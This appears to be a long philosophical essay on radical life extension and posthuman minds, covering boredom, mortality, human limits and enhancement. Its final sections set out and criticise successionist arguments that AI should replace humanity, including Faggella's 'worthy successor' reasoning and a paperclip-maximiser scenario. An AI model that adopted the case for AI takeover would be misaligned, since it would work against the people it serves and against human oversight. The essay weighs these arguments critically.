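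A defender of Williams could also say that looking forward to dinner is not a reason to be alive, but that seems too strict. Plenty of old people who have finished their life's work still want to go on for the sake of their garden, their coffee and their friends. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, distinguish self-focused desires, such as wanting to eat a warm biscuit, from other-focused ones, such as wanting one's child to enjoy it. Other-focused desires may last longer because new people keep arriving. A woman can be delighted by her tenth great-grandchild even though having a great-grandchild is no longer a new experience for her.

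Some projects may also be too large to finish. *Is Immortality Desirable?* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2020) raises the question of whether a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works would ever learn everything or grow tired of learning. She might do either, but it is hard to see why she would have to.

The philosopher A. G. Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's conclusion. Gorman accepts that people with certain unusual psychological features might enjoy living forever, but argues that no one has good reason to bet on being one of them.

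### Lives one can leave

How risky that bet is depends on whether one can get out of it. Danaher complains in another piece for the IEET that people in this debate often talk past one another because they mean different things by an immortal life. An immortal person may never age but still be killed by a falling tree. She may be safe from accidents but able to die when she chooses. Or she may be unable to die at all, even if she wants to.

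Being unable to die would be terrifying, since even a tiny chance of permanent misery would be a chance of infinite misery. But transhumanists don't need to recommend that. Someone who can choose to die risks, at most, the time between becoming tired of life and deciding to end it, as Elina did.

But choosing to die might be harder than it sounds. First Things' *Extreme Prolongevity or the Dilemma of Vampires* (2009) doubts that an act of will could replace natural necessity. We accept death partly because we can't avoid it and partly because we decline first. Kass quotes Montaigne, who noticed that he clung less to life when he had a fever, and who was grateful that nature leads us down a gentle slope. A healthy 900-year-old would have no such decline, so she might be bored for centuries and still be too frightened to die, or feel that she couldn't do it to her family.

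This is a real drawback, but ageing is a brutal way to avoid it. We would not injure someone to make it easier for her to leave a party. The problem could be worse in one respect for a planet-sized mind. If it housed millions of other people, as some of the Extropians imagined, it couldn't switch itself off without killing them or finding them somewhere else to live.

### Seriousness, beauty and virtue

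Evidence that long lives stay interesting would not reassure Kass, because he thinks mortality also makes us serious, deepens our love and sense of beauty, and makes virtue possible.

His argument about interest is the weakest. If we lived 20 years longer, he asks, would professional tennis players really enjoy playing 25 per cent more games? Would Don Juan feel better for having seduced 1,250 women instead of 1,000? Perhaps they would not be a quarter happier, but a smaller gain would still be worth having. The same reasoning would count against the last 20 years that medicine added to our lives.

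On seriousness, Kass quotes the psalm that asks God to "teach us to number our days", and argues that we pursue worthwhile things because the deadline is "not out of sight". First Things traces this idea to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who saw numbering our days as a source of creative depth. Kass contrasts us with Homer's gods, who are beautiful, ageless and frivolous, and pass the time watching mortals.

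Mortality can motivate people to finish things, as other deadlines do, but that motivation is not part of the value of what they do. A father sitting up with a sick child can take the night seriously without remembering that he himself will die. Kass also allows two exceptions. A strong desire to understand needs no deadline, and the best friendships seem able to grow indefinitely. He suspects such cases are rare, but they are close to what transhumanists most want longer lives for. A vast mind would be well equipped to go on learning, but it would have no friendships if it were solitary.

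Kass cites Wallace Stevens's line that death is the mother of beauty. Perhaps we love cherry blossom partly because it will soon wither. But people also find beauty in the night sky, which looks much the same from one century to the next, and many mathematicians find it in proofs, which never decay.

Virtue is a better case, because someone who cannot die cannot risk her life for anyone. "The immortals cannot be noble," Kass writes. He admires Odysseus for refusing Calypso's offer of immortality so that he could go home to his ageing wife. This argument counts against being unable to die, but not against merely ceasing to age, because people who don't age can still be killed. A firefighter who might live for another 5,000 years risks far more than an ordinary one by running into a burning building. The practical worry is that ageless people would have so much to lose that they would never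 take such risks.

### At what age a rescue turns bad

*Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism* (Yudkowsky, 2007) begins with a six-year-old girl lying unconscious on a railway track. Obviously we should save her, and we should also cure a 45-year-old man of a debilitating illness. If these are cases of a general rule that life and health are good, then it is also good to save a 95-year-old from dying of old age and to restore a 120-year-old to full vigour. Someone who disagrees has to say at what age saving a life stops being good, and why. Yudkowsky sees no reason for the rule to stop at any age, so he has no objection to a life of a million years. He treats the physical possibility of such a life as a separate question that only experiment can settle.

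The question is awkward for anyone who thinks there is a proper age to die, as Kass more or less admits. He considers adding ten years to the human lifespan, then fifteen, then twenty, and says we have no principle for deciding where to stop.

Williams could answer it more easily by saying that there is no such age, because what matters is whether the person still has something to live for. Yudkowsky's rule assumes that the extra years contain "happiness, fun, laughter, challenge, and learning", which Williams expects to run out. The rule's simplicity can't settle that disagreement, because simple rules often fail in extreme cases, as when a medicine that helps at one dose kills at twenty times that dose.

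Kass can also reply that he praises the general limit, not individual deaths. A teacher may gladly give one student an extra day for an essay but still refuse to abolish deadlines. In the same way, it might be right to rescue each person in danger and yet bad for all of us if nobody ever had to die. However, extra time for one student is unfair only because the others don't get it, whereas a cure for ageing could go to everyone. And if Kass wants to keep the limit because it motivates us, we should first try ways of motivating people that don't require them to die.

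Many transhumanists suspect that arguments like Williams's are a form of consolation, and that people learned to call death wise and natural because they had to make peace with something they couldn't avoid. Bostrom's *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005) satirises this attitude. In the story, a dragon eats thousands of people every day, and the victims' neighbours explain that being eaten gives life its meaning. *Cryonics* (1991), a magazine for people interested in having their bodies frozen after death, counted Williams among the philosophers it called "apologists for death".

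The suspicion is reasonable, but a comforting argument may still be sound, and readers of Cryonics had found a consolation of their own. Kass himself points out that few cultures have treated mortality as a blessing, and that most have promised something after death. He takes this to show that people don't really want more of the same life but long for wisdom, wholeness or God, which no number of extra years would provide. Even if he is right, extra years can be worth having without satisfying our deepest longings, just as a holiday can.

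### Making room for the young

Kass's essay ends with children, whom he calls "life's answer to mortality". He thinks most people, however healthy, eventually stop seeing the world with fresh eyes. Little shocks them, and their nobler ambitions fade. In his view, each new generation brings back hope and boldness, but only if the old make way for it. Jonas argued similarly that death is the counterpart of birth, and that the world needs people who are seeing it for the first time.

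If the population stayed at eight billion, longer lives would mean fewer births, because the number of births each year equals eight billion divided by the average lifespan.

| Average lifespan | Births a year | Share of people under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 years | 100 million | 22.5% |
| 1,000 years | 8 million | 1.8% |
| 1 million years | 8,000 | 0.002% |

In a world of million-year lifespans, most people would hardly ever meet a child. That would be a great loss even if every adult were happy and never bored. But it would be a loss to the world, and it doesn't show that death is good for the person who dies. Children would also be this rare only if the population stayed the same size. People who could turn planets into computers could presumably make room for more children, at least for a long time, although one planet-sized mind would use matter that could have supported a great many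 of them.

The jadedness that Kass describes may also be less permanent than he thinks. He attributes it to experience rather than bodily decline, but nobody has yet had 80 years of experience with the brain of a 20-year-old, so we can't separate the effects of experience from those of an ageing brain.

### Whether anything could matter without a limit

Scheffler makes the full constitutive claim in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He argues that stages of life such as childhood and old age get their meaning from their place in a life of limited length. He also argues that much of what we care about, from health to courage, makes sense only because we are in danger of illness, injury and loss. Above all, limited time forces us to decide what is worth doing, and Scheffler thinks that valuing things depends on having to make such decisions. In his view, a life without death would hardly be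 a human life.

The Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox* compares this with the political philosopher John Rawls's account of justice. Rawls held that questions of justice arise only when goods are moderately scarce. If food were unlimited, nobody would need rules for sharing it. Scheffler likewise considers a moderate scarcity of time one of the "conditions of value".

The claim that nothing could matter to an immortal is hard to believe if taken literally. Someone who could never die would still mind being burned. Believers in hell have thought endless torment the worst fate imaginable, and that belief is coherent. If pain can matter without death, so can relief from pain and the kindness of whoever provides it.

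Scheffler may reply that creatures like us could not have come to value things as we do without mortality. That is more plausible. But we need scarce opportunities in order to choose, and an endless life would still contain many of them, though it would involve fewer irreversible choices than ours does. A daughter takes her first steps only once, and a father who is away that week has missed them forever. A woman with infinite time still can't marry two people who each insist on being her only spouse. She can also hurt a friend so badly that the friendship never recovers.

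Scheffler's point about stages is harder to answer, because an endless life could have no overall shape. But it might still have chapters, and few of us decide what to do each day by considering the shape of our whole lives.

### What a growing mind changes

Bostrom agrees with part of Williams's argument. He says in a footnote that an extremely long life would become static or repetitive unless the person's mind kept growing. The science-fiction writer Vinge makes the same point in *Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay that helped to popularise the idea of runaway machine intelligence. He argues that a mind that stayed at the same capacity would, after a few thousand years, look more like a "repeating tape loop" than a person.

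Jonas saw a similar difficulty in memory. A mind with limited room must either lose its past to take in anything new, or keep its past and have no real present. Growth would solve this, and the mind would not need to be as large as a planet. If storage increases in step with mass, remembering a million years as fully as we remember a century requires 10,000 times as much storage, or a brain of 14 tonnes. A billion years would need 14,000 tonnes, about the weight of a medium-sized ship. Understanding may need to grow as well as storage, but the fear of boredom alone is no obvious reason to grow to the mass of the Earth.

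Growth also makes the other half of Williams's dilemma worse, because the more a mind changes, the less its life has to do with what the original person wanted. Vinge asks what "fellow-feeling" such a mind could have with the soul it used to be. Forgetting involves the same tradeoff. It would keep old pleasures fresh, since a person who had forgotten *Hamlet* could enjoy it for the first time again, but it would also weaken the psychological connectedness that makes her later life her own.

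One reply to Williams is that a person doesn't have to want an endless life all at once, even if he is right that she can't look forward to the whole of it. At 80, she may want another century because of the projects she has then. At 180, she will have new projects, partly growing out of the old ones, and may want another century for their sake. If this continues, she will never have a reason to die, even though at 80 she could not have wanted what she wants at 80,000.

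This answer adequately defends living on. It gives less support to someone who wants to become a planet-sized mind, because she is looking forward to a distant outcome that may have little to do with anything she wants now.

### When nothing needs doing

A mind that never tired might still have nothing to do. Bostrom, in *Deep Utopia* (2024), supposes that people have developed superintelligent AI safely and used it well. Machines do every practical task better than humans can, and human nature has become fully malleable. He calls this condition "post-instrumental" because nobody needs to do anything as a means to something else. *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) calls the problem an "existentialist threat", as opposed to the threat to our existence that he wrote about in *Superintelligence*. Even self-improvement would be pointless as a project if an AI could do it for us.

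In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares practical necessities, such as earning the rent and brushing our teeth, to the hard outer skeleton that holds an insect's soft parts together. Without these necessities, he says, we might become "contented pleasure blobs".

This suggests that Kass may have credited death with something that comes from need. In a world where machines do everything better than people can, a woman with 80 years to live would be as mortal as we are, but her efforts would make no practical difference. A doctor who never ages, working in a city with an epidemic, would have as much to be serious about as any doctor alive today. Need and death are still connected in her case, since her patients need her because they can die, but she doesn't have to be dying herself.

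People in Bostrom's world could alter their own brains, so they could easily abolish the feeling of boredom. Williams would object, because he thought of boredom as something like a perception that one's life has become poor. Numbing it would be like taking a painkiller and continuing to walk on a broken ankle. That is a fair objection to a person who makes herself fascinated by counting blades of grass, but it has less force against someone who restores her old enthusiasm for astronomy, because astronomy is worth being enthusiastic about.

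In the interview, Bostrom describes what could make up a good life. He starts with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly, then adds the appreciation of beauty, truth and goodness, and then artificial purposes. Golfers adopt an arbitrary goal and agree to pursue it only with clubs, and people in a solved world could similarly set themselves tasks that ruled out help from machines.

Such purposes may seem fake, but Bostrom replies that other people can give us real ones. If a friend you care about wants you to do something yourself, no machine can do it for you. He admits that the bare example is a little "hokey", and it would be odd for friends to invent wishes just to keep each other busy. But ordinary life contains better examples. A tradition may survive only if people carry it on themselves, and a bride may be disappointed to learn that an AI wrote her best friend's speech.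 He also expects us to notice "quiet values" that we now overlook because of more urgent needs, such as honouring our ancestors or giving our lives a beautiful shape.

Most of the real purposes on this list come from other people, so a society of posthumans could have plenty of them even if its members never died. A single planet-sized mind with no company would have only whatever remained for it to discover and artificial purposes, such as the goals of a game, which might occupy it for a billion years.

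Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* quotes reviewers who found that the book surveys possible answers more than it chooses between them, and one who complained that it runs out of time on page 427 with the main question still open. But the question may trouble us more than it would trouble our descendants. Minds that grew up in a solved world might not miss having to be useful, just as we don't miss having to hunt.

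### An end a very long way off

A planet-sized mind would not live forever. Vinge says "immortality" but immediately corrects this to a lifetime as long as we can make the universe survive. The stars will burn out, and accidents will happen before then. If the mind had a one in a billion chance of being destroyed each year, it would last a billion years on average and have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of reaching ten billion. Bostrom doubts that mortality is essential to who we are, but remarks that even if it were, a vastly longer healthy life would be compatible with it.

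So the constitutive claim, read strictly, is no objection to planet-sized minds, since they would be mortal. Scheffler could answer that a billion years is too long for time to be scarce, but scarcity depends on how much one wants to do. A mayfly that lived for a month would have more time than it needed, while a historian with 50 years may have to abandon half the books she hoped to write. A billion years might likewise be too short for a mind that wanted to understand every living thing in the galaxy.

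Williams would probably care little about the eventual end of the universe and more about whether the mind could choose to die. If the mind had lost its reasons to live after 10,000 years, a death due in a billion years would come far too late to help, and if it still had them, death would be a misfortune whenever it came.

Kass would not be satisfied, because he wants a deadline that people can see. He therefore objects to very long lives as well as endless ones, and he has to explain why people can see the deadline clearly enough with our present lifespan but would not with one of 300 years. A posthuman who agreed with him could set her own date of death, as golfers accept the rule that they must use clubs, but she could always postpone it.

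## Whether human limits are part of what is good

Death is only one of the limits a planet-sized mind would leave behind. It would also know far more than we do, rarely need help, find most of our tasks effortless, and have no flesh to tire or fall ill. Someone who would gladly escape death may still see something good in these other limits.

A limit can matter to something good in three ways:

- *As a means.* Carrying water up a hill makes people strong. If they could get just as strong in some other way, they would lose nothing by installing a pump.
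- *As part of the good.* Climbing a mountain is an achievement only because it is hard. Someone who takes a helicopter to the top gets the view but not the achievement.
- *As a tie to beings like us.* A good dinner matters to creatures that get hungry. A creature that never eats would gain nothing from it, and need not be missing out.

Only the mountain example involves the claim that a limit is part of the good itself. If a limit is just a means, transhumanists can look for another means to the same end. They can't do that with the mountain, because without the difficulty there is no achievement. The dinner example raises the question of whether creatures like us have any reason to want the goods of a very different creature.

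### Talents nobody chose

In *The Case Against Perfection* (The Atlantic Monthly, 2004), Sandel objects to what he calls hyperagency, the ambition to remake nature, including our own, to suit our desires. He thinks this ambition is a bigger problem with enhancement than making success too easy. He argues that sport honours natural talent as well as effort. Baseball fans admire Pete Rose, who had no great natural gifts and succeeded through determination, but they also admire Joe DiMaggio, who made the game look effortless. Nobody thinks a mediocre basketball player who trains harder than Michael Jordan deserves more acclaim. Sandel believes drugs and genetic engineering corrupt sport by turning talent into something we manufacture.

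Sandel thinks that not controlling our talents also makes us humbler and more willing to help one another. Today a coach can blame a player for standing in the wrong place, but if players could choose their bodies, he might blame one for being too short. Healthy people share the cost of illness through insurance partly because they don't know who will fall ill. If genetic tests could tell them, the lucky ones would leave the scheme. Likewise, Sandel fears that successful people who had chosen their talents would feel they owed others nothing.

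These benefits are real, but our limits seem to be only a means to them. A government can legally require healthy people to stay in an insurance scheme. *Normal Human Variation* points out that our present levels of solidarity and openness depend partly on arbitrary biological and social facts, and that enhancement might raise them. Luck would also remain, since a girl whose parents selected her talents would have done no more to earn them than DiMaggio did to earn his. Bostrom responds similarly to the claim that vulnerability helps people grow morally. He says a posthuman could be vulnerable too, and that being able to grow without such prompting would itself be a strength.

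Sandel's last worry is that mastery would leave us "with nothing to affirm or behold outside our own will", which seems to describe a mind that had turned a whole planet into itself. Kahane (2011), in *Mastery Without Mystery*, replies that nobody could be in that position. No mind can change the past or the laws of nature, or make two plus two equal five. What is good does not depend on anyone's whims, and other people have wills of their own. We can master only what lies outside our will, so mastering something usually makes us aware of how it resists us.

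Kahane admits that a spoiled child whose every wish comes true can lose sight of all this. A planet-sized mind that spent its time in simulated worlds of its own design might do the same. The best protection would be other minds of about its own size, since it could not simply rewrite them.

### Five goods

Achievement needs difficulty, but there is little danger of running out of it. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead means examining about 35 times as many positions. If a mind 82 doublings larger than ours could examine 2⁸² times as many, it could look only

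log(2⁸²) / log(35) ≈ 16

moves further ahead, or eight for each player. Good players don't examine every line, but many other problems also become harder much faster than a mind could grow. A planet-sized mind could still strive. Whether it could have particular human goods depends on which limits they need.

Sport needs the limits of a particular kind of body. Running 100 metres in ten seconds is impressive for a two-legged animal but has no meaning for a planet-sized mind. One critic, discussing posthuman expansion on a New Atlantis blog, argues that steroids degrade a runner's accomplishment because it is no longer entirely hers. He adds that a chess player who consults a computer loses the satisfaction of winning by her own skill, even if the software is on a chip in her brain. That seems right if the chip gives her moves she doesn't understand. But if she sees further ahead because she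 has a better memory, the moves are as much hers as a naturally gifted player's are.

Bostrom distinguishes a gold medal, whose value depends on how the athlete won it, from health, which is worth having however we come by it. He thinks posthuman capacities would be valuable like health. A planet-sized mind could therefore enjoy its intellect without having earned it, but it would need rules and worthy opponents to enjoy winning. It could steer a human body round a track, but it would have to cut that body off from the rest of itself for the race to be a real contest. It would lose human sport, though it could probably have something similar in games we couldn't follow.

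**Courage** needs danger. First Things' *Friendship and Tragedy* describes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's view that courage, political commitment and love of friends lead good people to risk great loss far more often than bad people do. A planet-sized mind with a spare copy around another star would risk little by facing an explosion. It could still show another kind of courage, for example by taking seriously an argument that might show its last million years of work to be worthless.

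Even if courage is impossible without danger, that may not be a reason to keep the danger. We admire courage largely as a response to dangers we would rather not have. Hardly anyone thinks we should have kept smallpox so that nurses could keep showing courage.

**Friendship** needs at least two minds, so a solitary giant could not have it. Two planet-sized minds could be friends, though if one were here and the other had taken Jupiter's place, a message would take more than half an hour each way. At a human pace of thought, that would be like writing letters, and people have kept up close friendships by post. A bigger problem is that friends help each other in trouble, and minds that never needed help would lose that part of friendship. Perhaps they would still depend on each other in some ways. For example, each might keep the other's backup copy, which would require a good deal of trust.

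**Discovery** requires ignorance. A planet-sized mind would probably keep this good more fully than any other, because there would always be harder questions. People who stayed human might lose more of it. Brennan describes Agar's worry that enhanced scientists would produce theories that ordinary scientists could accept only on authority. Most of us already accept quantum mechanics that way, but a human physicist can at least hope to understand the answer to the question she has spent her life on.

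Parenthood is Sandel's best example. We don't choose our children for their qualities, as we partly do our friends and spouses, so having them teaches what the theologian William F. May calls an "openness to the unbidden". Sandel still approves of medicine and education, and agrees with May that parents owe their children both a love that accepts them and a love that tries to improve them. He thinks ambitious parents can get this balance wrong with tutors and tennis camps as well as by genetic engineering.

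A planet-sized mind that specified every detail of its offspring would be making something more like a product than a child. It could choose to leave much of the design to chance. Kahane argues that acting to preserve the unbidden is nearly self-defeating, because it also exercises control. But parents who ask the doctor not to tell them their baby's sex have made a choice and still get a surprise. It would be harder to preserve a child's need for care. If new minds started fully formed, nobody would have to bring them up, and the good of raising them would disappear.

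New goods might make up for such losses, as they have before. Bostrom quotes the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who wrote in 1924 that people had greeted every great invention, "from fire to flying", as an insult to some god, and that new biological inventions struck them as indecent and unnatural. Hardly anyone now regrets anaesthetics or piped water. But people who grow up after a change may not know what they have missed. Some societies without writing had reciters who knew enormous poems by heart. Few of us can do that now, but we have libraries. That seems a good exchange, though we lost something of value. We can judge it because we know roughly the value of what we lost and what we gained, whereas we know very little about what a planet-sized mind would gain.

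### Greater by what measure

The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks the word "superhuman" encourages us to overlook what we value in ourselves. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she describes asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". AI systems can solve far more problems now than they could then, but that doesn't answer her question of whether solving problems better is enough to make something more than human.

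Hofmann (2017) similarly complains in *Limits to human enhancement* that people who discuss enhancement often confuse "better" with "more". Both points apply to anyone who measures a mind by its mass or speed. Bostrom's definition of a posthuman partly avoids both criticisms because it covers emotion as well as intellect. But it requires only one greatly enlarged capacity, so a being with a perfect memory and no sympathy for anyone would qualify. Vallor's argument gives us a reason not to assume that a mind would become conscious, kind or funny just by growing, but it is no objection to a planet-sized mind that is all three.

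### A better life or a different one

Like Kass, Nussbaum discusses Calypso's offer to make Odysseus a god, but she asks whether the offer makes sense. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, quote her 1990 essay "Transcending Humanity", where the offer begins to look like one "not so much of a better life, but of a different life". People who identify with their current aims might wonder whether they would survive the change in any meaningful sense. Nussbaum thinks it is incoherent to want to leave behind the conditions that make us human and still expect a higher life *for us*.

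She approves of internal transcendence, in which people become wiser, braver or fairer within a human life, and rejects external transcendence, the wish to live as another sort of being. Volkman and Gabriels apply the distinction to AI, and prefer AI "mentors" that draw on several traditions of wisdom to argue with people to an AI that gives them the right answers to moral questions.

Nussbaum builds on the Aristotelian idea of "flourishing". IEET's *We Can Flourish as More than Human* explains that flourishing means having a life that goes well, which takes more than pleasure or getting what one wants. Showing that posthumans would be cheerful therefore doesn't refute her. If what counts as going well depends on the kind of creature one is, a human may have as little to gain from becoming posthuman as a clover has from becoming a rhododendron.

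Bostrom thinks two worries lie behind the plant comparison. One, about identity, is that a clover that became a rhododendron would cease to exist. The other is that a thriving clover does just as well as a thriving rhododendron, so neither is the better thing to be. He accepts the second point for plants, but a person's interests, unlike a plant's, depend partly on what she cares about, and her present way of life doesn't settle what they are. A farmer has reason to tend her crops while she is a farmer, but that is no reason for her to remain one. Similarly, our need for sleep is no reason to refuse to become creatures that don't need it.

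Most of us would gladly give up the need for sleep, but a mother would not take a pill that ended her interest in her children, even if she knew she would never miss it afterwards. Bostrom accepts that people can have interests of this kind, which give them reason to avoid changes that would remove those interests. He denies only that human nature gives everyone the same ones. If our nature is to be rational animals, he adds, greater powers of reasoning would let us fulfil it better. This is a good answer to anyone who derives our interests from a single human function, but it is weaker against Nussbaum, who can point to many things that people care about for their own sake, including love, play and taking part in politics.

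Owen Goldin argues that Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities can help us decide how far to transform humanity, with less risk of bias than relying on disgust, as Kass recommends. But Nussbaum uses the list mainly to set a minimum that everyone should be able to reach, which doesn't tell us where to stop. A posthuman could exceed the minimum for nearly every capability on the list, though a planet-sized mind might lack those that require a human body.

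Agar ties value to our kind more directly. His *species-relativism* is the view that experiences and ways of life that members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another. In Brennan's account, we value human feats because we can accurately imagine performing them. A fan who has run for a bus has some idea of what a sprinter is doing, but nobody knows what it would be like to run at 100 miles an hour. Enhanced spectators might learn to love such races, but Agar replies that we should decide by the values we have now, not those we would acquire. He therefore supports moderate enhancement, which would make us better at things we already care about, and rejects radical enhancement, which could make those things seem trivial.

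It is reasonable for one person to choose this way, but that doesn't show that posthuman lives would be bad. It also isn't clear why species should be what matters. A monk and a racing driver belong to the same species and may find each other's pleasures incomprehensible, while an intelligent alien with good hearing might love Bach. More plausibly, goods depend on capacities and interests, and some of ours could survive extensive enhancement.

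*Adapting Ourselves, Instead of the Environment* adds that technology has already changed both us and the position from which we decide which values to preserve. Reading and writing, for example, changed human thought enormously, so it is hard to say where internal transcendence ends. Still, learning to read is different from becoming a planet. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, calls posthumanity an unintelligible concept with no moral force. That is too strong for a healthy 170-year-old who plays games with her friends. It is closer to the truth for a mind the size of the Earth, because we can describe its mass and heat but not what it would be like to be one.

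### Equal standing

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama believes that human dignity is based on an essence all humans share, which he calls Factor X in his 2002 book "Our Posthuman Future". It is the whole that reason, language and feeling form together, rather than any one of them. He also warns that our virtues depend on our faults, so people who could never be jealous might be unable to love. On this view, improving one human trait may damage the others and weaken our claim to equal respect. *Normal Human Variation* quotes his remark that the "first victim of transhumanism might be equality."

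*Normal Human Variation* replies that biological differences are already an important cause of inequality, and that we may need enhancement within the normal range to achieve equality. This is a good argument for helping people who are badly off, but it gives us no reason to worry less about planet-sized minds. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom 2005) argues that humans and posthumans could both have dignity, so respecting one would not require looking down on the other.

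Agar is less confident. He reasons that rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and persons have more, so there might be a further level for "post-persons". If post-persons treated us as we treat sheep, they might experiment on us and think it justified. One answer is that full moral status may have a threshold. Einstein was much cleverer than his neighbours but had no greater right to life. If so, a planet-sized mind would be wrong to treat us like sheep, though it might do so anyway.

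### Moving the limits slowly

Agar's objections are strongest against a sudden leap. Brennan's weak transhumanism would spread the change over many generations, so that each generation could enjoy goods that suit its own abilities. To make sure that nobody experiences a radical change, he compares each new enhancement with what the person could do at the age of two or later. Any enhancement that would take her far beyond those abilities has to come before she is two, when she has no settled values to disrupt.

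Brennan admits that humanity could still lose something, even if every generation were happy with its own step. Distant descendants might be unable to relate to us or care about what we achieved. They might be interested in us as their ancestors, but he points out that we care much less about the history of *Homo erectus* than about our own. Even if we had evolved from *Homo erectus* only 500 years ago, he thinks our interest would be mainly biological, and we would still look to *Homo sapiens* for our philosophy and science. He accepts this loss for the sake of progress, and would let any generation stop if the changes were making life worse. But a generation that no longer cared about human friendship or sport would not see losing them as a reason to stop.

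Some people might refuse every enhancement, much as the Amish avoid much modern technology. Goods that depend on human limits would probably last longest among them. If one of them later wanted to join the enhanced majority, moderate enhancements might never let her catch up. Brennan would then allow her a radical one. He would first require the kind of assessment that some countries require before voluntary euthanasia, because he thinks she might be ending her life as the person she was.

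## Becoming such minds or being replaced by them

Brennan's plan leaves some room for people who refuse, because everyone else changes slowly and by choice. But a planet-sized mind could also appear without any human being changing at all. It could come about in three ways:

- *Growth:* people alive at the start enlarge their own minds, step by step, because they want to.
- *Descent:* each generation has children slightly more capable than itself, until its remote descendants are as large as planets.
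- *Replacement:* people build an AI that was never human, and it takes humanity's place.

If we grew into a planet-sized mind, we would be that mind, and if it descended from us, we would be its ancestors, but if it replaced us, we would at most have built it. These differences are large for us, though the results might look the same to an astronomer in another solar system.

In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) gives the investor Peter Thiel as an example of someone who wants growth. An interviewer asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. He hesitated for so long that the interviewer remarked on it, and then said yes. He added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, but would rather keep his own body than be a computer program that simulated him. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI,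 has signed up with a company that hopes to preserve his brain for uploading. If Torres is right that an upload would be somebody else, uploading is a form of replacement, even if the customer believes otherwise.

### Which arguments carry over

Most of the case for posthuman minds assumes growth, and parts of it fail for the other routes.

| Argument | Growth | Descent | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
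| Greater capacities make better lives | Applies | Applies | Applies only if the AI has experiences |
| The best ways to exist may lie outside the human range | Applies | Applies | Applies, but so may the worst |
| Becoming posthuman is like growing up | Applies, at least to the early steps | Applies within each generation | Does not apply |
| People who want longer, healthier lives should have them | Applies | Applies to those who get them | Does not apply |
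| Opponents are biased towards the status quo | Applies in part | Applies in part | Hardly applies |

A girl benefits from growing up, but not from being replaced by a cleverer girl. The evidence about very old people and fine musicians is also weaker when the question is replacement by AIs, because it comes from humans, and an AI might have quite different feelings or none. The Reversal Test for bias has little force against someone who objects to being replaced. A mother who refused to exchange her daughter for either a brighter or a duller child would not have to explain why her daughter's intelligence was ideal.

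The case for replacement therefore depends on the claim that a world of such minds would be better than a human one, which Bostrom did not defend. Someone could accept his whole paper and still have no reason to welcome an AI takeover. Cohen's reason to keep what already exists is also strongest against replacement, because replacing humans can't be described as improving them.

AI might still do a great deal for living people, such as curing their diseases, but it could do that without taking their place.

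### The case for a successor

Successionism is the view that AI should take over from humanity as its rightful heir, even if humanity ends. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel describes meeting some of its supporters at an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025. Daniel Faggella, the AI market researcher who organised it, wants people to create a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. The audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

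Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Consciousness, with the moral value it makes possible, may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe.
2. Humanity carries it at present, but may not be its best carrier.
3. AI could spread it much further, and could create forms of bliss and value that we can't imagine.
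4. So we should let AI take over, even if humans die out.

We could accept the first three steps and reject the last, because humans could pass on what is valuable to AI without dying out themselves. Faggella needs a further premise, perhaps that humans would get in the way or would use up matter and energy that AI could put to better use.

Samuel objects to the whole point of view. She writes that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the universe requires us to step aside, but it doesn't show that an AI's life would be worth less than ours, since a conscious AI would be valuable to itself in the same way.

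Other supporters put more weight on evolution or destiny. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the effective accelerationism movement, describes it as having faith in the universe's drive towards greater intelligence. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis thinks creating our successors might fulfil humanity's purpose, and that she compares humans to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. Elon Musk used the same comparison in October 2026, when he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Many readers took him to mean that AI should replace us, though AI could reach the stars while people stayed at home. Musk had once opposed succession in an argument with Google co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "speciesist" for preferring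 humans to digital minds.

An AI researcher at the symposium told Samuel that it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI systems learn from human writing and would carry on the human spirit. Something would live on, but we would not say that humanity had survived, just as we would not say that a city had survived a plague that killed everyone in it and left its library standing.

Hanson treats replacement by AIs as a form of descent. In a passage quoted in *The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković, 2026), he says that future AIs with human-level abilities will be "literally our descendants", and that natural selection favours instincts to side with one's descendants, however strange they are. But natural selection works through inheritance, and an AI inherits none of our genes, though it may inherit our knowledge and some of our habits of thought, as a pupil does from a teacher. Even if we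 should count such an AI as a descendant, natural selection is no guide to what is good. And although parents expect their children to outlive them, they don't expect their children to push them out.

### What a successor would need

Scott Alexander (2024), in *Should The Future Be Human?*, starts with two stories. In one, AIs with recognisable hopes and dreams live peacefully with people for a while. They then set off with some cyborgs to settle the galaxy, and remember their human forebears fondly. Their art is as far beyond us as *Ulysses* would be beyond a caveman, but it is still art. In the other story, an AI that wants only to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, without ever being conscious. Alexander expects something in between, and lists what would make him more willing to accept AI as a successor:

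- It should be conscious. If consciousness belongs to only a few kinds of information processing, a very capable AI might not have it.
- It should consist of distinct individuals. Millions of copies of one system might behave more like a hive mind than a nation.
- It should care about art, science and philosophy. Almost any AI would study physics, because physics is useful, but music may be an accident of how human brains developed.

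A solitary planet-sized mind would fail the second requirement, even if it loved music. Grant's trillions of uploads in one shared reality would be more likely to meet all three.

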